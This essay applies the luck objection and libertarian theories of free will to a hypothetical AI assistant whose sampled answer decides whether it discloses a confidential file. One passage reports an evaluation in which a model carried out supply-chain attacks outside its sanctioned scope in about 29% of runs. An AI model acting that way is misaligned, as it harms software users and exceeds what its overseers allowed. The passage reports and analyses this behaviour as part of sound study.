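Suppose a quantum device supplies each draw as the assistant answers, and the draws are objectively chancy. When the assistant discloses the file, nothing in the past or the laws of nature has ruled out a refusal, so it has the open alternative that libertarians require and that Ernie lacked in the original story. Critics of libertarianism think this openness does not help make the assistant responsible, because if nothing settled whether it would disclose the file, the assistant did not settle it either.

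*Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Chance* (Mackie 2018) gives the basic argument that indeterminism rules out free will. On this argument, free will requires both alternatives and control over which of them comes about, and indeterminism allows for the alternatives but rules out the control.

The luck objection applies only to some kinds of indeterminism. Mackie gives examples of chance events that don't threaten freedom, such as undetermined events in a distant galaxy, a chance meeting between someone's parents, or a risk of dropping dead before making a decision. The objection applies when chance settles which of two things an agent does, given the same past up to the moment of acting. A chance event in the assistant's training is more like the parents' meeting, so the objection applies here to the random draws that select the assistant's answer.

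### Hume and Hobart on uncaused acts

David Hume argued in 1748 that actions are brief, and that an action brings a person credit or discredit only if it comes from something lasting in her character. In 1934 R. E. Hobart went further and compared an undetermined act of will to an idea that a demon has thrown into someone's mind. Their argument has two premises:

1. A person deserves praise or blame for an act only if her own character and motives produced it.
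2. Her character and motives do not produce an undetermined act.
3. So nobody deserves praise or blame for an undetermined act.

The second premise wrongly equates "undetermined" with "uncaused". Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1971 that a cause need not guarantee its effect. She borrowed an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, in which a bomb is wired to a Geiger counter near some radioactive material. Nothing determines whether the counter will reach the reading that triggers the bomb, but if the bomb goes off, we know what caused the explosion. An agent's reasons could likewise cause a choice without making it inevitable.

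Suppose the user of a sampled model claims to be a manager with an urgent need for the file, and this raises the probability of disclosure from 0.001 to 0.3. If the decoder assigns disclosure to the lowest draws, a draw of 0.2 leads to disclosure with the claim and refusal without it, so the claim made a difference to this particular answer. Hobart's demon is more like a fault that inserts the file into the answer regardless of what the model has computed.

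In *Must Indeterminate Rational Actions Be Random?*, Anton (2025) defends libertarians on this point, though she is not one herself. She calls something an "enough-reason" if an agent could act on it, given the current state of the world and the laws of nature, but might not. In one of her examples, Gwen's uncle Charlie is on life support. He has told her he never wanted machines to keep him alive, and she also stands to inherit his money. If she turns off the machine out of respect for his wishes, those wishes explain what she did, even if nothing guaranteed she would do it.

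The assistant could likewise have enough reason to disclose the file and also enough reason to refuse. Whichever reason it acted on would explain its answer, so Hume and Hobart's argument fails as it stands. But the assistant had the same reasons in the runs where it refused.

### Van Inwagen's rollback argument

In his rollback argument, from *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), Peter van Inwagen imagines that Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. After she chooses, God returns the universe to its exact state a minute earlier and lets events run again, a thousand times. If her choice is undetermined, she will tell the truth in some replays and lie in others, and the proportion of truthful replays will settle near some figure. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone who watched 726 replays would feel sure that the outcome of the 727th would be a matter of chance. He concludes that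 the original choice was also a matter of chance, because nothing distinguishes it from the replays.

The argument can be set out like this:

1. If an act is undetermined, its frequency in replays from the same state would settle near a fixed value.
2. If the frequency would settle in this way, what happens in any one replay is a matter of chance.
3. The original act is no different from a replay.
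4. If it is a matter of chance what an agent does, it is not up to her.
5. So no undetermined act is up to the agent.

Suppose that a single token decides whether the assistant discloses the file, that disclosure has a probability of 0.3, and that God keeps returning the universe to its state just before that token is drawn. The weights, prompt and scores are the same in every replay, and so is everything the assistant believes and wants. The expected number of disclosures in 1,000 replays is 300, with a standard deviation of about 14.5 (√(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7)), so about 95% of such series would contain between 272 and 328 disclosures. The remaining replays in each series would end in refusals, although they began from the same state.

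Lara Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance* (2013), rejects the first premise. She argues that an undetermined act need not have any definite probability, so we cannot assume that the frequency would settle. For example, if one disclosure were followed by two refusals, then four disclosures, then eight refusals, and so on, the share of disclosures would keep swinging between about one third and two thirds. If human choices had no definite probabilities, the replays would give us no grounds for attributing those choices to chance.

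Buchak's reply can defend at most human choices against the luck objection, because the softmax formula gives the assistant's disclosure a definite probability. The quantum device doesn't change this, since the engineers would have chosen it because its draws follow a known distribution. A libertarian who relies on her reply has to hold that free human choices, unlike sampled tokens, have no definite probabilities.

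Another reply is that the frequency is stable but does not take the choice away from the agent. Someone who forgives her brother in 700 of 1,000 replays may have a good reason each time, and we can learn something about her from the 700. We can also learn something about the assistant's dispositions from its 300 disclosures, since a more discreet assistant would have produced fewer. Those dispositions explain the total, but not why this particular run was one of the 300.

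Van Inwagen also imagines someone who knows a discreditable secret about a friend and knows there is an objective chance she will reveal it. He doubts that she is in a position to promise her silence. An assistant with a 30% disclosure rate could hardly make such a promise honestly. But if its rate were one in a million, the promise would seem honest, even though each refusal to disclose would still be undetermined. The example may therefore show only that unreliable agents should not make promises. Van Inwagen continued to believe in free will, but admitted that he could not explain how it is possible.

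### Rerunning a model from a saved state

An engineer can come close to returning a model to an earlier state, which nobody can do with a human being. She loads the same weights, restores the calculation up to the deciding token, and samples again from there a thousand times. Van Inwagen had to stipulate that Alice was in the same state before each choice, but the engineer can check this for the model. If the arithmetic repeats exactly, the assistant was in the same state before it disclosed as before it refused, with no hidden difference in mood or attention.

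But the engineer restores only the saved state, not the whole universe, so the quantum device and everything else outside that state have changed between reruns. A pseudorandom generator with a new seed for each rerun would also produce about 300 disclosures, so the experiment shows only that the assistant's beliefs, goals and dispositions don't determine the outcome. It doesn't show that the past and the laws of nature also fail to determine it, or that the assistant lacks control over an outcome that its beliefs and goals don't determine.

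Frequencies from published tests are even further from a rollback. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The institute gave the model simulated cybersecurity exercises with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29% of runs, the model carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which means trying to plant malicious code in software that other people use. Nobody had asked for this, and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the figure as 29.2%.

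That is close to the imaginary assistant's 30%, but the runs did not share a starting state. Souly and colleagues ran each of 100 scenarios five times, for up to 200 turns, while other models simulated the tested model's surroundings. They call the scenarios "seeds", but these are written descriptions, not numbers that start a random number generator. Two runs of one scenario could also differ because the simulated surroundings responded differently. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to such behaviour in early tests, 26 of 50 runs ended in a complete attack. When the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, 4 of 49 did.

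The 29.2% figure is therefore an average over situations with different rates. Five runs are also too few to estimate the rate for one scenario. Even if the chance of an attack were 29.2% in every scenario, about 18% of scenarios would show no attack in five runs. To test Astra as van Inwagen tests Alice, the researchers would have to save one state and repeat the next step from it many times.

### Two agents alike until the choice

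Alfred Mele's version of the luck objection needs no replays or frequencies. Mackie illustrates it with Jane, another of van Inwagen's characters, who is agonising over whether to confess a lie to John. In the actual world she confesses. If her choice was undetermined, there is another possible world with the same laws and the same past in which her counterpart, Twin-Jane, stays silent. The argument then runs as follows:

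1. Jane and Twin-Jane have the same abilities, character and state of mind until the moment of choice.
2. So nothing about them explains why Jane confesses and Twin-Jane does not.
3. If nothing about them explains this difference, it is just a matter of luck.
4. If the difference is just luck, Jane's confession is not free.

The luck objection has the same structure when two runs of the assistant diverge at a quantum random draw. The assistant's reasons for disclosing may explain why it disclosed in one run, and its reasons for refusing may explain why it refused in the other, but neither set of reasons explains why the two runs ended differently.

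Anton thinks critics of libertarianism often ask too much of explanations. In another version of her example, Gwen turns off the machine against her uncle's wishes because she wants his money. That explains what she did. To explain why she didn't wait for him to die naturally, we can add that she was impatient and didn't care what he wanted. Such contrastive explanations have no obvious limit, since we can always ask about another alternative. Anton argues that once we know someone's reason for acting, it can be a mistake to demand a further reason behind it.

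Her argument shows that an undetermined act can make sense. Whether it answers Mele is less clear, because he can accept that Jane had a good reason to confess and still ask what makes her, rather than luck, responsible for the difference between her and Twin-Jane. The assistant's case is also less favourable than Jane's. The different draws explain why it disclosed in one run and refused in another, and this contrastive explanation refers to nothing that the assistant wanted or believed.

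Compatibilists often use the luck objection against libertarians, but Mackie warns them to be careful. Most compatibilists are confident that people have free will, although they don't claim to know that determinism is true. Many ordinary decisions may therefore be undetermined. If being undetermined would make those decisions unfree, these compatibilists' confidence is unjustified.

Mackie therefore suggests that compatibilists should allow an act to be free despite this kind of indeterminism. Jane has good reasons for both options, and nobody coerces or manipulates her, so compatibilists can count her as free whichever she chooses. They must accept that she doesn't control which choice occurs, and deny that freedom requires such control. Libertarians can't simply adopt this answer, because it relies on conditions for freedom that a determined agent could also meet. A compatibilist who would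 hold the assistant responsible when it uses a seeded generator can still do so after engineers install the quantum device.

The seeded assistant also shows that luck of this kind doesn't require indeterminism. Two runs with different seeds differ from Mele's case because their generators started in different states. But if the generator isn't part of the assistant, nothing about the assistant explains why one run ended in disclosure and the other in refusal. Mackie notes that Neil Levy and Mirja Pérez de Calleja have raised a similar luck problem for compatibilists, which arises even when the past and the laws of nature determine the act. If this sort of luck excuses the assistant, it does so whether or not the generator is deterministic.

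### What settles the choice

Van Inwagen offers a physical picture of Jane's decision. An electrical pulse in her brain is approaching a fork. If it goes left she will confess, and if it goes right she will stay silent, but nothing determines which way it will go. Jane cannot make it go left, because then its going left would not be undetermined. Mackie draws a short argument from this picture:

1. Nothing determines the outcome of an indeterministic process.
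2. To control the outcome would be to determine it.
3. So nobody can control the outcome.

Some libertarians, such as O'Connor, hold that the agent himself causes his decision. They can reply that he determines the outcome even though earlier events don't. Mackie points out that agent causation is controversial and that Mele can still ask why Jane caused the decision to confess when Twin-Jane, with the same past, caused the decision to stay silent.

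Agent causation also fits the assistant badly, because the assistant's scores and the quantum draw already determine the token. To make a difference, the assistant as an agent would have to influence the draw. Over many runs, the draws would then either depart from the device's known distribution or match it by a remarkable coincidence.

Derk Pereboom's disappearing agent objection is aimed at libertarians who do without agent causation and say that an agent's reasons cause her choice without determining it. He imagines someone whose moral reasons favour a decision and whose self-interest opposes it, with equal strength:

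1. To be responsible for a decision, an agent must settle whether it occurs.
2. On this libertarian view, she contributes to the decision only through events such as having certain reasons.
3. Those events leave it open whether the decision occurs, and nothing else about her settles it.
4. So she is not responsible for the decision.

Anscombe's bomb example doesn't answer this objection, because Pereboom can agree that the agent's reasons caused her decision. He asks what she contributed to the outcome after her reasons had left it open. The objection also applies when the reasons are unevenly balanced. In the assistant's case, the reasons for and against disclosure set the probabilities at 0.3 and 0.7, and then a separate device produces a number.

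The most natural reply is that an agent settles a matter simply by deciding it. When Jane confesses, she settles whether she will confess, and there is no further act of settling to look for. The reply is harder to apply to the assistant, because engineers can identify the component that picked the token and replace it without changing the reasons. The assistant settled the matter only if the sampler counts as part of it, and even then the part that made the difference does not respond to reasons.

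### Moore's physical indeterminism luck objection

Dwayne Moore locates the problem in the physical events that underlie a decision. As Moore explains in *Lemos on the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, his argument has six steps:

1. A physical cause brings about an act without determining it.
2. The agent has no control over that physical cause.
3. An agent who has no control over an act's cause has no control over the act.
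4. If the agent cannot control whether the act occurs, its occurrence is a matter of luck for her.
5. If its occurrence is a matter of luck, she does not freely bring it about.
6. If its occurrence is a matter of luck, she is not morally responsible for it.

In Moore's example, Shanice is deciding whether to take an exciting job in a distant city or stay near her family. She takes the job. Her decision is completely caused by undetermined events in her brain, and she has no control over how they turn out. Moore concludes that it is luck that she moves instead of staying.

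Libertarians who think that mental events are physical events can answer that these brain events were Shanice's reasons and efforts under another description, not something that happened to her. If her reasons are identical with the physical cause of her decision, then they caused it. Moore replies that this gives her only passive control, in which her reasons cause the act, and not active control, which would also require her to control whether they cause it.

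John Lemos agrees that passive control is not enough, since a kleptomaniac's desires also cause her thefts. He adds the conditions compatibilists usually set, such as responding to reasons and not being coerced. In his example, the wind blows Tom into another man, while Jerry bumps into the man because he wants to hurt him. Jerry has a kind of control that Tom lacks, even if physical events fully caused both collisions.

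Moore finds it odd for a libertarian to rely on this kind of control. Libertarians reject compatibilism because they think an agent determined by the remote past lacks control, however well she reasons. Moore calls that problem luck "from before", and holds that undetermined brain events produce similar luck "from below". If compatibilist conditions can't remove luck from before, he sees no reason to expect them to remove luck from below.

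He has a point against Lemos, but active control is a demanding requirement. If Shanice must control whether her reasons cause her decision, it seems fair to ask whether she must also control that exercise of control, and so on. Moore reports that Christopher Franklin avoids this regress by denying that exercising control over an action is something an agent does in addition to performing it.

Only part of the libertarians' answer applies to the assistant. Its weighing of reasons may be the same thing as the calculation of the scores, so its reasons may be a physical cause of the disclosure. But the random draw is also part of the cause, and it is hard to equate the draw with a reason or an effort. In Shanice's brain, the undetermined events may be part of her deliberation itself. A decoder draws a number after the calculation is finished, so the draw is not part of deliberation in this way,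 at least where a single token decides the outcome.

### Keshet on sampling and authorship

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet 2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, applies similar doubts directly to language models. Keshet argues that a responsible agent must be able to take on commitments and regard actions as its own, and that its thoughts must be about things in a way that has meaning for the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks the outputs of language models also get their meaning from people.

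Keshet argues that sampling doesn't change this, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". A model that gives different answers to the same prompt may look as if it were choosing, but it doesn't endorse an answer or commit itself to it when a decoder selects a token from a distribution. He thinks the same is true of models that write out their reasoning or compare several candidate answers, because they still select by statistical pattern or an outside score and don't recognise reasons as reasons.

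Keshet is right that random draws cannot give authorship to a system that lacks it, but this doesn't settle whether they would take authorship away from a system that already had it. By his own account, free will depends on responding to reasons and owning one's actions, not on indeterminism. If the assistant meets those conditions, as we have granted, his remark about sampling gives no separate reason to excuse the assistant.

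His description of training also needs correcting. He writes that sampling "is not used during training and is applied only at inference", when the finished model answers users. This is true of ordinary training on existing text, but not of reinforcement learning, in which the model's own sampled answers help determine how its weights change. OpenAI, for instance, credits improvements in GPT-6 Astra's alignment partly to changes in its grading during reinforcement learning.

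The error matters because Keshet infers from it that models learn without generating anything themselves or correcting their own output. After reinforcement learning, a model's tendency to disclose files may partly reflect its own earlier answers and the scores they received. This gives the model a larger causal role in forming its dispositions than he allows. It doesn't show that the model authored those dispositions, because the developer chose the scoring and the model may never have endorsed the result. Keshet's argument about meaning doesn't depend on the error.

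### Mickelson's reading of manipulation arguments

If undetermined choices involve luck, so does a long-standing character that nobody chose. In her chapter of *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*, Mickelson (2017) describes a view she and Levy have defended, that manipulation arguments are really about this luck in one's character, called constitutive luck.

Pereboom attributed Plum's lack of freedom to a deterministic process. Mickelson and Levy think the better explanation is that nobody, manipulated or not, is responsible for being the kind of person he is. Their explanation draws on Galen Strawson, who argued that truly free action would have to begin with the agent creating its own nature, which nobody can do, whether or not determinism is true. On this reading, manipulation arguments support the conclusion that free action is impossible, which threatens libertarians as much as compatibilists.

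Mickelson finds some support for this reading in Mele's story, in which Plum might have collapsed. If that chance doesn't make Plum free, restricting the argument to deterministic worlds looks arbitrary, and a defender could add cases until the conclusion covered every possible agent.

If she is right, the quantum device can't help make the assistant responsible for its answers. The draws affect which answer it gives, but the assistant didn't create the existing dispositions that gave each answer its probability. Its character is therefore already a matter of luck, and the device at most adds luck in the outcome.

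Taylor Cyr's work gives two reasons to resist this conclusion. If he is right about a child's first responsible act, constitutive luck alone does not rule out responsibility. He also denies that manipulated and ordinary people are relevantly alike in indeterministic worlds. If he is right about that too, the argument does not extend to those worlds.

Cyr's claim about the child seems hard to reject without accepting Strawson's demand that responsible agents create themselves, which would excuse everybody. His contrast between manipulated and ordinary people offers the assistant less help, because it relies on people's ability to revise the characters they started with. The assistant's fixed weights gave disclosure a probability of 0.3 before any user sent the prompt, and they will do so again the next time unless somebody retrains it.

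## Where event-causal libertarians need the chance to fall

If Martians controlled all of someone's decisions remotely, over a link that might fail at any moment, her decisions would be undetermined, but no libertarian would call them free. Balaguer (2023), in *Libertarianism*, uses a case like this to show that libertarians need more than indeterminism. The agent must make the decision herself, and the indeterminism must help to explain why it is hers. He also describes someone whose desires give each of her choices a probability of at least 0.9999999. Her choices may well be her own, but the indeterminism doesn't help to explain why.

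Event-causal libertarians hold that an agent's own reasons and efforts cause her free choices without determining them. They disagree about where in this process chance should occur. A language model uses random numbers at several points, so it might meet one philosopher's requirement at one point but nobody's at another. To give the model the best case, suppose that all the numbers come from quantum devices whose outputs are objectively chancy.

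### Chance while the agent is trying

Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, requires chance only at certain moments in a person's life. He argues that to be ultimately responsible for an act, a person must be at least partly responsible for anything that was a sufficient cause or motive for it. If her character made the act inevitable, she must have helped to form that character through earlier voluntary acts. Those acts may have had sufficient causes too, and the regress ends only if some acts in her life had none. Kane calls these self-forming actions. Once they have shaped her character, she can act freely even when that character leaves her only one option.

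Self-forming actions happen when someone is torn, like the businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to a meeting. Kane imagines two networks of neurons in her brain, one working towards a choice to help and the other towards a choice to go on. Each disturbs the other, so the noise that might stop her from choosing to help comes from her own desire to get to the meeting. She chooses when one network reaches a threshold. Since she was trying to make both choices, whichever one she makes is something she was trying to do.

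To show that an agent can control an undetermined result, Kane points to people who succeed although chance might have stopped them. A husband swings his arm down on his wife's glass table, and undetermined events in his nerves leave it open whether the table will break. If it breaks, he can't plausibly blame chance. The odds don't seem to matter either. If three assassins have a 50%, an 80% and a 100% chance of killing a prime minister, and all succeed, they are equally guilty. Kane concedes that chance reduces their control over the result, but denies that it reduces their responsibility when they succeed. He thinks people need to control only the larger process to which their neurons contribute, not the individual neurons.

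Laura Ekstrom, another event-causal libertarian, objects that chance between trying and succeeding only diminishes an agent's control. The assassin cases don't fully answer this objection, because each assassin had decided to kill before chance played any part. The businesswoman had not yet decided. She was trying to do both the decent thing and the selfish thing, and it is hard to see why she should deserve credit or blame only for the effort that happened to succeed. *Kane is Not Able* endorses a further objection by Leigh Vicens, that "making an effort" normally means trying to do something intentional. An effort to form an intention would then require an intention to form that intention, which the paper reports Vicens as calling nonsensical.

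In Kane's revised account, *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism* (2021), the two efforts no longer happen at once. John, a character borrowed from van Inwagen, badly needs money and is thinking of stealing from a church poor box. When his reasons incline him towards stealing, he makes an effort to choose it, against the resistance of his moral qualms. If the effort fails, he has not yet chosen anything, not even to leave the money alone, and he may go on thinking until his reasons incline him the other way. Opposite choices therefore never follow from exactly the same deliberation, although Mele's luck objection assumes they could.

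This is an improvement, since John is only ever trying to do one thing at a time. But some luck remains. If his effort succeeds at noon, another possible John with the same past fails at noon, thinks for another minute and goes home. Kane accepts that self-forming choices keep a "residual arbitrariness". He compares someone who makes such a choice to a novelist whose heroine reaches a crisis before her character is developed enough to settle what she will do.

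Kane also now rejects the label "event-causal", because he thinks mental states alone are not enough for an action. In an example from Donald Davidson, a climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought so unnerves him that he lets go by accident. His desire and belief cause him to let go, but Kane thinks an action also requires the agent to guide the process, which the climber doesn't do. He sees an agent as a complex system that uses feedback to correct its course towards a goal, and he thinks a system can do this even when chance makes success uncertain.

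### Chance at the moment of choice

Balaguer puts the chance in the choice itself. He concentrates on torn decisions, in which someone has reasons for several options, has no view about which is best, and chooses while still feeling torn. For instance, Ralph orders chocolate pie while still torn between it and apple pie. Picking one of ten identical cans of soup isn't a torn decision, because nobody feels torn about it. A decision in which the agent already leans towards one option isn't one either, though Balaguer doesn't deny that it could be free.

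Ralph's decision is undetermined in the way Balaguer requires if each pie has about an even chance, to match Ralph's own neutrality, and nothing outside his conscious reasons and thought significantly affects which one he orders. Much else can be determined, including the fact that he will order one of these two pies. Balaguer then argues that Ralph controlled the choice:

1. Ralph's choice was conscious, intentional and purposeful.
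2. His reasons caused it without determining it.
3. Nothing outside his conscious reasons and thought significantly influenced which option he chose.
4. So the conscious choice was itself the event that settled the matter.
5. So Ralph did it, and nothing made him do it.

On this account, indeterminism rules out anything that would have destroyed Ralph's control, such as an unconscious compulsion that determined his choice, but it doesn't create that control. Balaguer accepts that quantum events settled which pie Ralph ordered, but he thinks these events were parts of the decision. If they had come before it, the decision would not have settled anything.

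Pereboom objects that Ralph's reasons may have caused a choice, but nothing caused it to be chocolate rather than apple, so Ralph did not control that. Balaguer answers that there are several kinds of control. Ralph may lack the kind that requires him to cause the difference, but he has another kind worth wanting, because his own conscious choice decided the matter. For Balaguer, whether this control gives Ralph "real" moral responsibility is a question about ordinary usage. This leaves largely open whether Ralph, or an AI assistant, deserves blame, since Pereboom can grant that Ralph has the control Balaguer describes but deny that it is enough for desert.

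It is also an open question whether human choices involve chance of this kind. A study by the neuroscientist John-Dylan Haynes seemed to suggest that they don't. His subjects chose which of two buttons to press, and brain activity predicted their choices seven to ten seconds before they were aware of deciding. But the predictions were right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Balaguer suggests that about a fifth of the subjects had unconsciously planned what to press. If brain activity predicted those subjects' choices perfectly and everyone else's no better than guessing, the overall success rate would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The other subjects' choices could still have been undetermined. In an AI assistant, engineers can introduce chance directly by putting a quantum device wherever a philosophical theory requires it.

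### Chance before the judgment

Ekstrom originally put the chance earlier, because she thought it mattered that we could have become different people. In her 2000 account, a preference is a desire that someone forms or keeps while aiming to desire what is good. A person's preferences, along with the beliefs she has formed by aiming at the truth, largely make up who she is. When she deliberates, the considerations that occur to her cause a preference without determining it, and nobody coerces her into forming it. Once formed, the preference may determine what she does. A writer might weigh a deadline against a lonely friend's invitation, form a preference for working, and then be unable to do anything else. She would be acting from her own character, which could have developed differently.

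Randolph Clarke and Derk Pereboom pointed out that, on this account, neither the writer's preference nor her decision was both self-directed and open to going otherwise. She could have formed a different preference, but no earlier preference of hers produced this one, so by Ekstrom's own standard it was not self-directed. Her decision to work was self-directed, but once she had the preference she could not have decided otherwise. Requiring each preference to come from an earlier one would not help, because it would start a regress.

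Ekstrom accepted the criticism and revised her account. In the new version, an act is directly free if the agent's own reasons, of whatever kind, cause it in the normal way without determining it, and if it does not result from compulsion, coercion or manipulation that she didn't arrange herself. The writer's decision to work can now be both her own and undetermined. Ekstrom denies that the agent disappears from such a decision. If the agent is present when her reasons determine what she decides, as compatibilists believe, Ekstrom sees no reason why the agent should be absent when they cause the decision without determining it.

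The revision closes the gap, but it moves the chance back to the choice, where the luck objection applies most directly. It also makes the account hard to use against a manipulation argument, because a directly free act must not result from manipulation. We would have to know that training is not manipulation before we could count the assistant's disclosure as free.

Dennett looks for a place where chance could help the libertarian by first considering places where it would not. In one example, a subject answers simple questions by pressing either a button or a pedal, and a randomiser containing radium determines which he must use. Nobody can predict whether he will move his finger or his foot, even though his answer to a question such as whether fish swim is easy to predict. Dennett then moves the chance inside the agent. A shopper wants a can of tomato soup, and a random event in her nervous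 system determines which of several hundred identical cans she reaches for. Her behaviour still makes sense, but chance has affected only something she didn't care about. As Dennett says, a libertarian would not be relieved to learn that a murderer's decision was determined and only the path of the fatal blow was undetermined.

Dennett therefore suggests putting chance earlier, at the stage when considerations occur to the agent. In his example, Jones has to choose between jobs in Chicago and at Swarthmore. She thinks of six considerations and, based on them, accepts the Swarthmore job. Afterwards she thinks of a seventh that would have made her choose Chicago. It may have been undetermined which considerations occurred to her in time, even if her judgment followed predictably from the ones that did. Information Philosopher's *What if Libertarians Had Accepted What Dan Dennett Gave Them in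 1978?* quotes Dennett's term for the source of these thoughts, "consideration-generator", and complains that libertarians largely ignored the proposal. Mele developed a similar view, known as modest libertarianism. Balaguer says that, as far as he knows, nobody has endorsed a theory of this kind, although Dennett and Mele both developed one.

The two-stage model is attractive because the agent's judgment comes after the chance. Jones can dismiss a consideration that occurs to her at random, or decide to keep thinking. Vicens recommends that Kane make a similar move and place the chance before any competing efforts. The main objection is that Jones doesn't control which thoughts occur to her, and once they have occurred, her decision may be as determined as anybody's in a deterministic world. Kane would accept undetermined considerations as part of the account, but he holds that they may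 only incline her towards a choice, and that self-forming choices must remain undetermined until she makes them.

Carter's *Deliberating Deliberative Libertarian Views* defends the two-stage model against Kane. In Carter's example, a man hurrying to a job interview sees an elderly woman who needs help crossing the road. By chance, a memory of his grandmother comes to mind. He judges that he should help, and about two seconds later he decides to help. Carter argues that libertarians fear determinism that runs from the beginning of the universe, whereas here the man's own judgment determines his decision. Kane would have to explain why chance during those two seconds makes the man free when chance just before them does not.

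Kane seems to owe an explanation, but so does Carter. If chance adds nothing in the last two seconds, we can ask what it adds in the two seconds before. The best answer is probably that an undetermined memory gives the man something to think about. He might have reminded himself that this woman was not his grandmother, whereas chance at the moment of decision leaves him no opportunity to respond.

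### Four places of chance in a model

Applied to the assistant, the four accounts give these results:

| Account | Starting weights and data order | Answers sampled in reinforcement learning | Sampled reasoning | Final answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kane | No | Partly: they shape later character, but the developer sets the reward | Partly: a failed effort can lead to more thinking | No: a failed effort becomes the opposite choice |
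| Balaguer | No | Same as for the final token | No, unless the assistant makes its choice there | Only if it is torn and the draw is part of the choice |
| Ekstrom | No | No: the training procedure forms the preference | Yes, if a preference can last for one conversation | Only on her revised account |
| Two-stage model (Dennett, Mele) | No | Only in the reasoning within each answer | Yes: the closest match | Not needed |

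The first column is easy to defend because, when the computer draws the starting weights, there is no agent to try anything, feel torn or weigh considerations. These draws do mean that nothing fixed the assistant's character from the start, which was part of what Ekstrom wanted, but she also wanted the agent's own evaluation to shape that character. The draws also don't satisfy Kane's requirement of ultimate responsibility, because the assistant is no more responsible for the random numbers than for the developer's plan.

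The order of the data is a slightly less clear case, since some capacities may exist by the time the last batches arrive. But the assistant doesn't choose anything when it trains on existing text. The shuffle determines which passages change its weights and when, which is closer to something that happens to a person than to anything she does.

Reinforcement learning is a better comparison for Kane's self-forming actions. Suppose that late in training the assistant already has the capacities we have granted it, and a prompt gives it strong reasons both to help a user and to protect a secret. Chance affects which answer it gives, and the answer then helps change its weights. Its later character thus depends partly on what it did when its motives conflicted.

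The act affects the agent's character differently in the two cases. A businesswoman who walks past the assault probably becomes a little more likely to walk past another. An assistant that discloses the file becomes less likely to disclose it again if the developer rewards refusals, but more likely if the developer rewards disclosure. Under GRPO, a refusal doesn't change the assistant's character if every other answer in its group is also a refusal, however hard the choice was. Even if an answer is the assistant's own act, the developer decides how it will shape the assistant's character.

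Parents also reward and punish children, and we don't conclude that children never form their own characters, which is a fair reason not to treat the reward as a complete obstacle. But a child can resent a punishment, or decide that it was unjust and carry on as before, whereas training updates the weights whether or not the assistant has evaluated the reward. The comparison would be closer if the assistant scored its own answers by values it had thought about, though those values would still have come from earlier training.

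Answers sampled during training matter less on the other accounts. Ekstrom requires the agent's evaluation to form the preference, but here the training procedure forms it, even if chance and the assistant's answers contribute. Balaguer's account concerns individual decisions, not their effect on character, so he would have to judge an answer in training by the same standard as an answer to a real user. A two-stage theorist would look only at the reasoning that led to the answer.

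Sampled reasoning fits the two-stage model well. The assistant writes out some thoughts before it answers the supposed manager. In one run it writes that the user might be an impostor and refuses, while in another the thought doesn't come up and it discloses. Suppose the thought has an 11% chance of coming up at each of ten steps, and the assistant refuses if and only if it comes up. The thought would then never come up, and the assistant would disclose, in about 31% of runs (0.89¹⁰). With twenty steps, it would disclose in about 10%. Like Jones, an assistant that can keep thinking has some influence over how much depends on luck.

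The comparison is imperfect because chance isn't confined to what comes to mind. The decoder samples every word of the reasoning, including the words in which the assistant weighs a consideration and reaches a conclusion. Engineers could reduce the mismatch by sampling the reasoning and then using greedy decoding for the answer. The comparison also assumes that the answer depends on the written reasoning. If the assistant would have disclosed whatever it had written, the considerations in the text made no difference to the answer. And many draws only affect wording, like the choice among identical cans of soup.

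Some philosophers would accept chance throughout deliberation. McCall and Lowe object that van Inwagen's replay argument wrongly places the indeterminism in a single act of choice. They treat decision-making as a continuous indeterministic process. Reasoning generated with thousands of random draws is closer to such a process than a single draw at the end is, although each draw is still a separate event.

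Sampling during the reasoning also gives Kane some of what he wants. Because the assistant can respond to what it has already written, it may begin to argue for disclosure, run into an objection and return to the question, much as a failed effort sends John back to his deliberation. Ekstrom's original account fits too, if the reasoning leads the assistant to form a preference that then determines its answer. But Ekstrom thought of preferences as part of a lasting character, and this one may disappear when the conversation ends. For Balaguer, these draws come too early unless the assistant makes up its mind during the reasoning, as it probably has if it writes "I will send the file" and then simply does so.

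The final token fits Kane's revised account poorly. Kane says that an undetermined effort succeeds "despite the indeterminism and not because of it". If disclosure has a probability of 0.3 and refusal 0.7, the assistant would always refuse under greedy decoding, so when it discloses, it does so only because of the random draw. If its reasoning has first raised the probability of disclosure to 0.98, the assistant will usually disclose despite the draw. But when it doesn't disclose, it refuses, whereas John would have gone on thinking. A decoder has to output something, so a failed effort can become the opposite choice, which is what Kane revised his account to avoid.

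The same assistant raises a problem about settled character. *Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism* argues that Kane's naturalism implies that all choices are undetermined, and that he therefore cannot distinguish acts that form a character from acts that follow from one. Whether or not this is right about people, something similar is true of an assistant with ordinary sampling, because the softmax formula gives every token some probability even when the assistant is in no doubt about what to do.

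Balaguer's account fits the timing of the final token, but a 0.3 probability of disclosure suggests that the assistant leans towards refusal rather than being torn. An operator can make disclosure rarer still by lowering the temperature, without changing the assistant's reasons. The operator's setting would then be an outside influence on the odds, and Balaguer thinks such influences leave a torn decision at most partly free. If disclosure and refusal were the only options and had equal scores, each would have a probability of 0.5 at any temperature. The operator therefore could not shift a torn assistant's odds this way, but the random draw would still have to count as part of the assistant's choice.

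### Whether the draw comes from the agent

The quantum device supplies a number in the same way whatever the assistant is deciding, whether the next token will reveal a secret or complete the word "Tuesday". Its randomness seems very different from the noise in the businesswoman's brain, which Kane traces to the conflict between her own desires.

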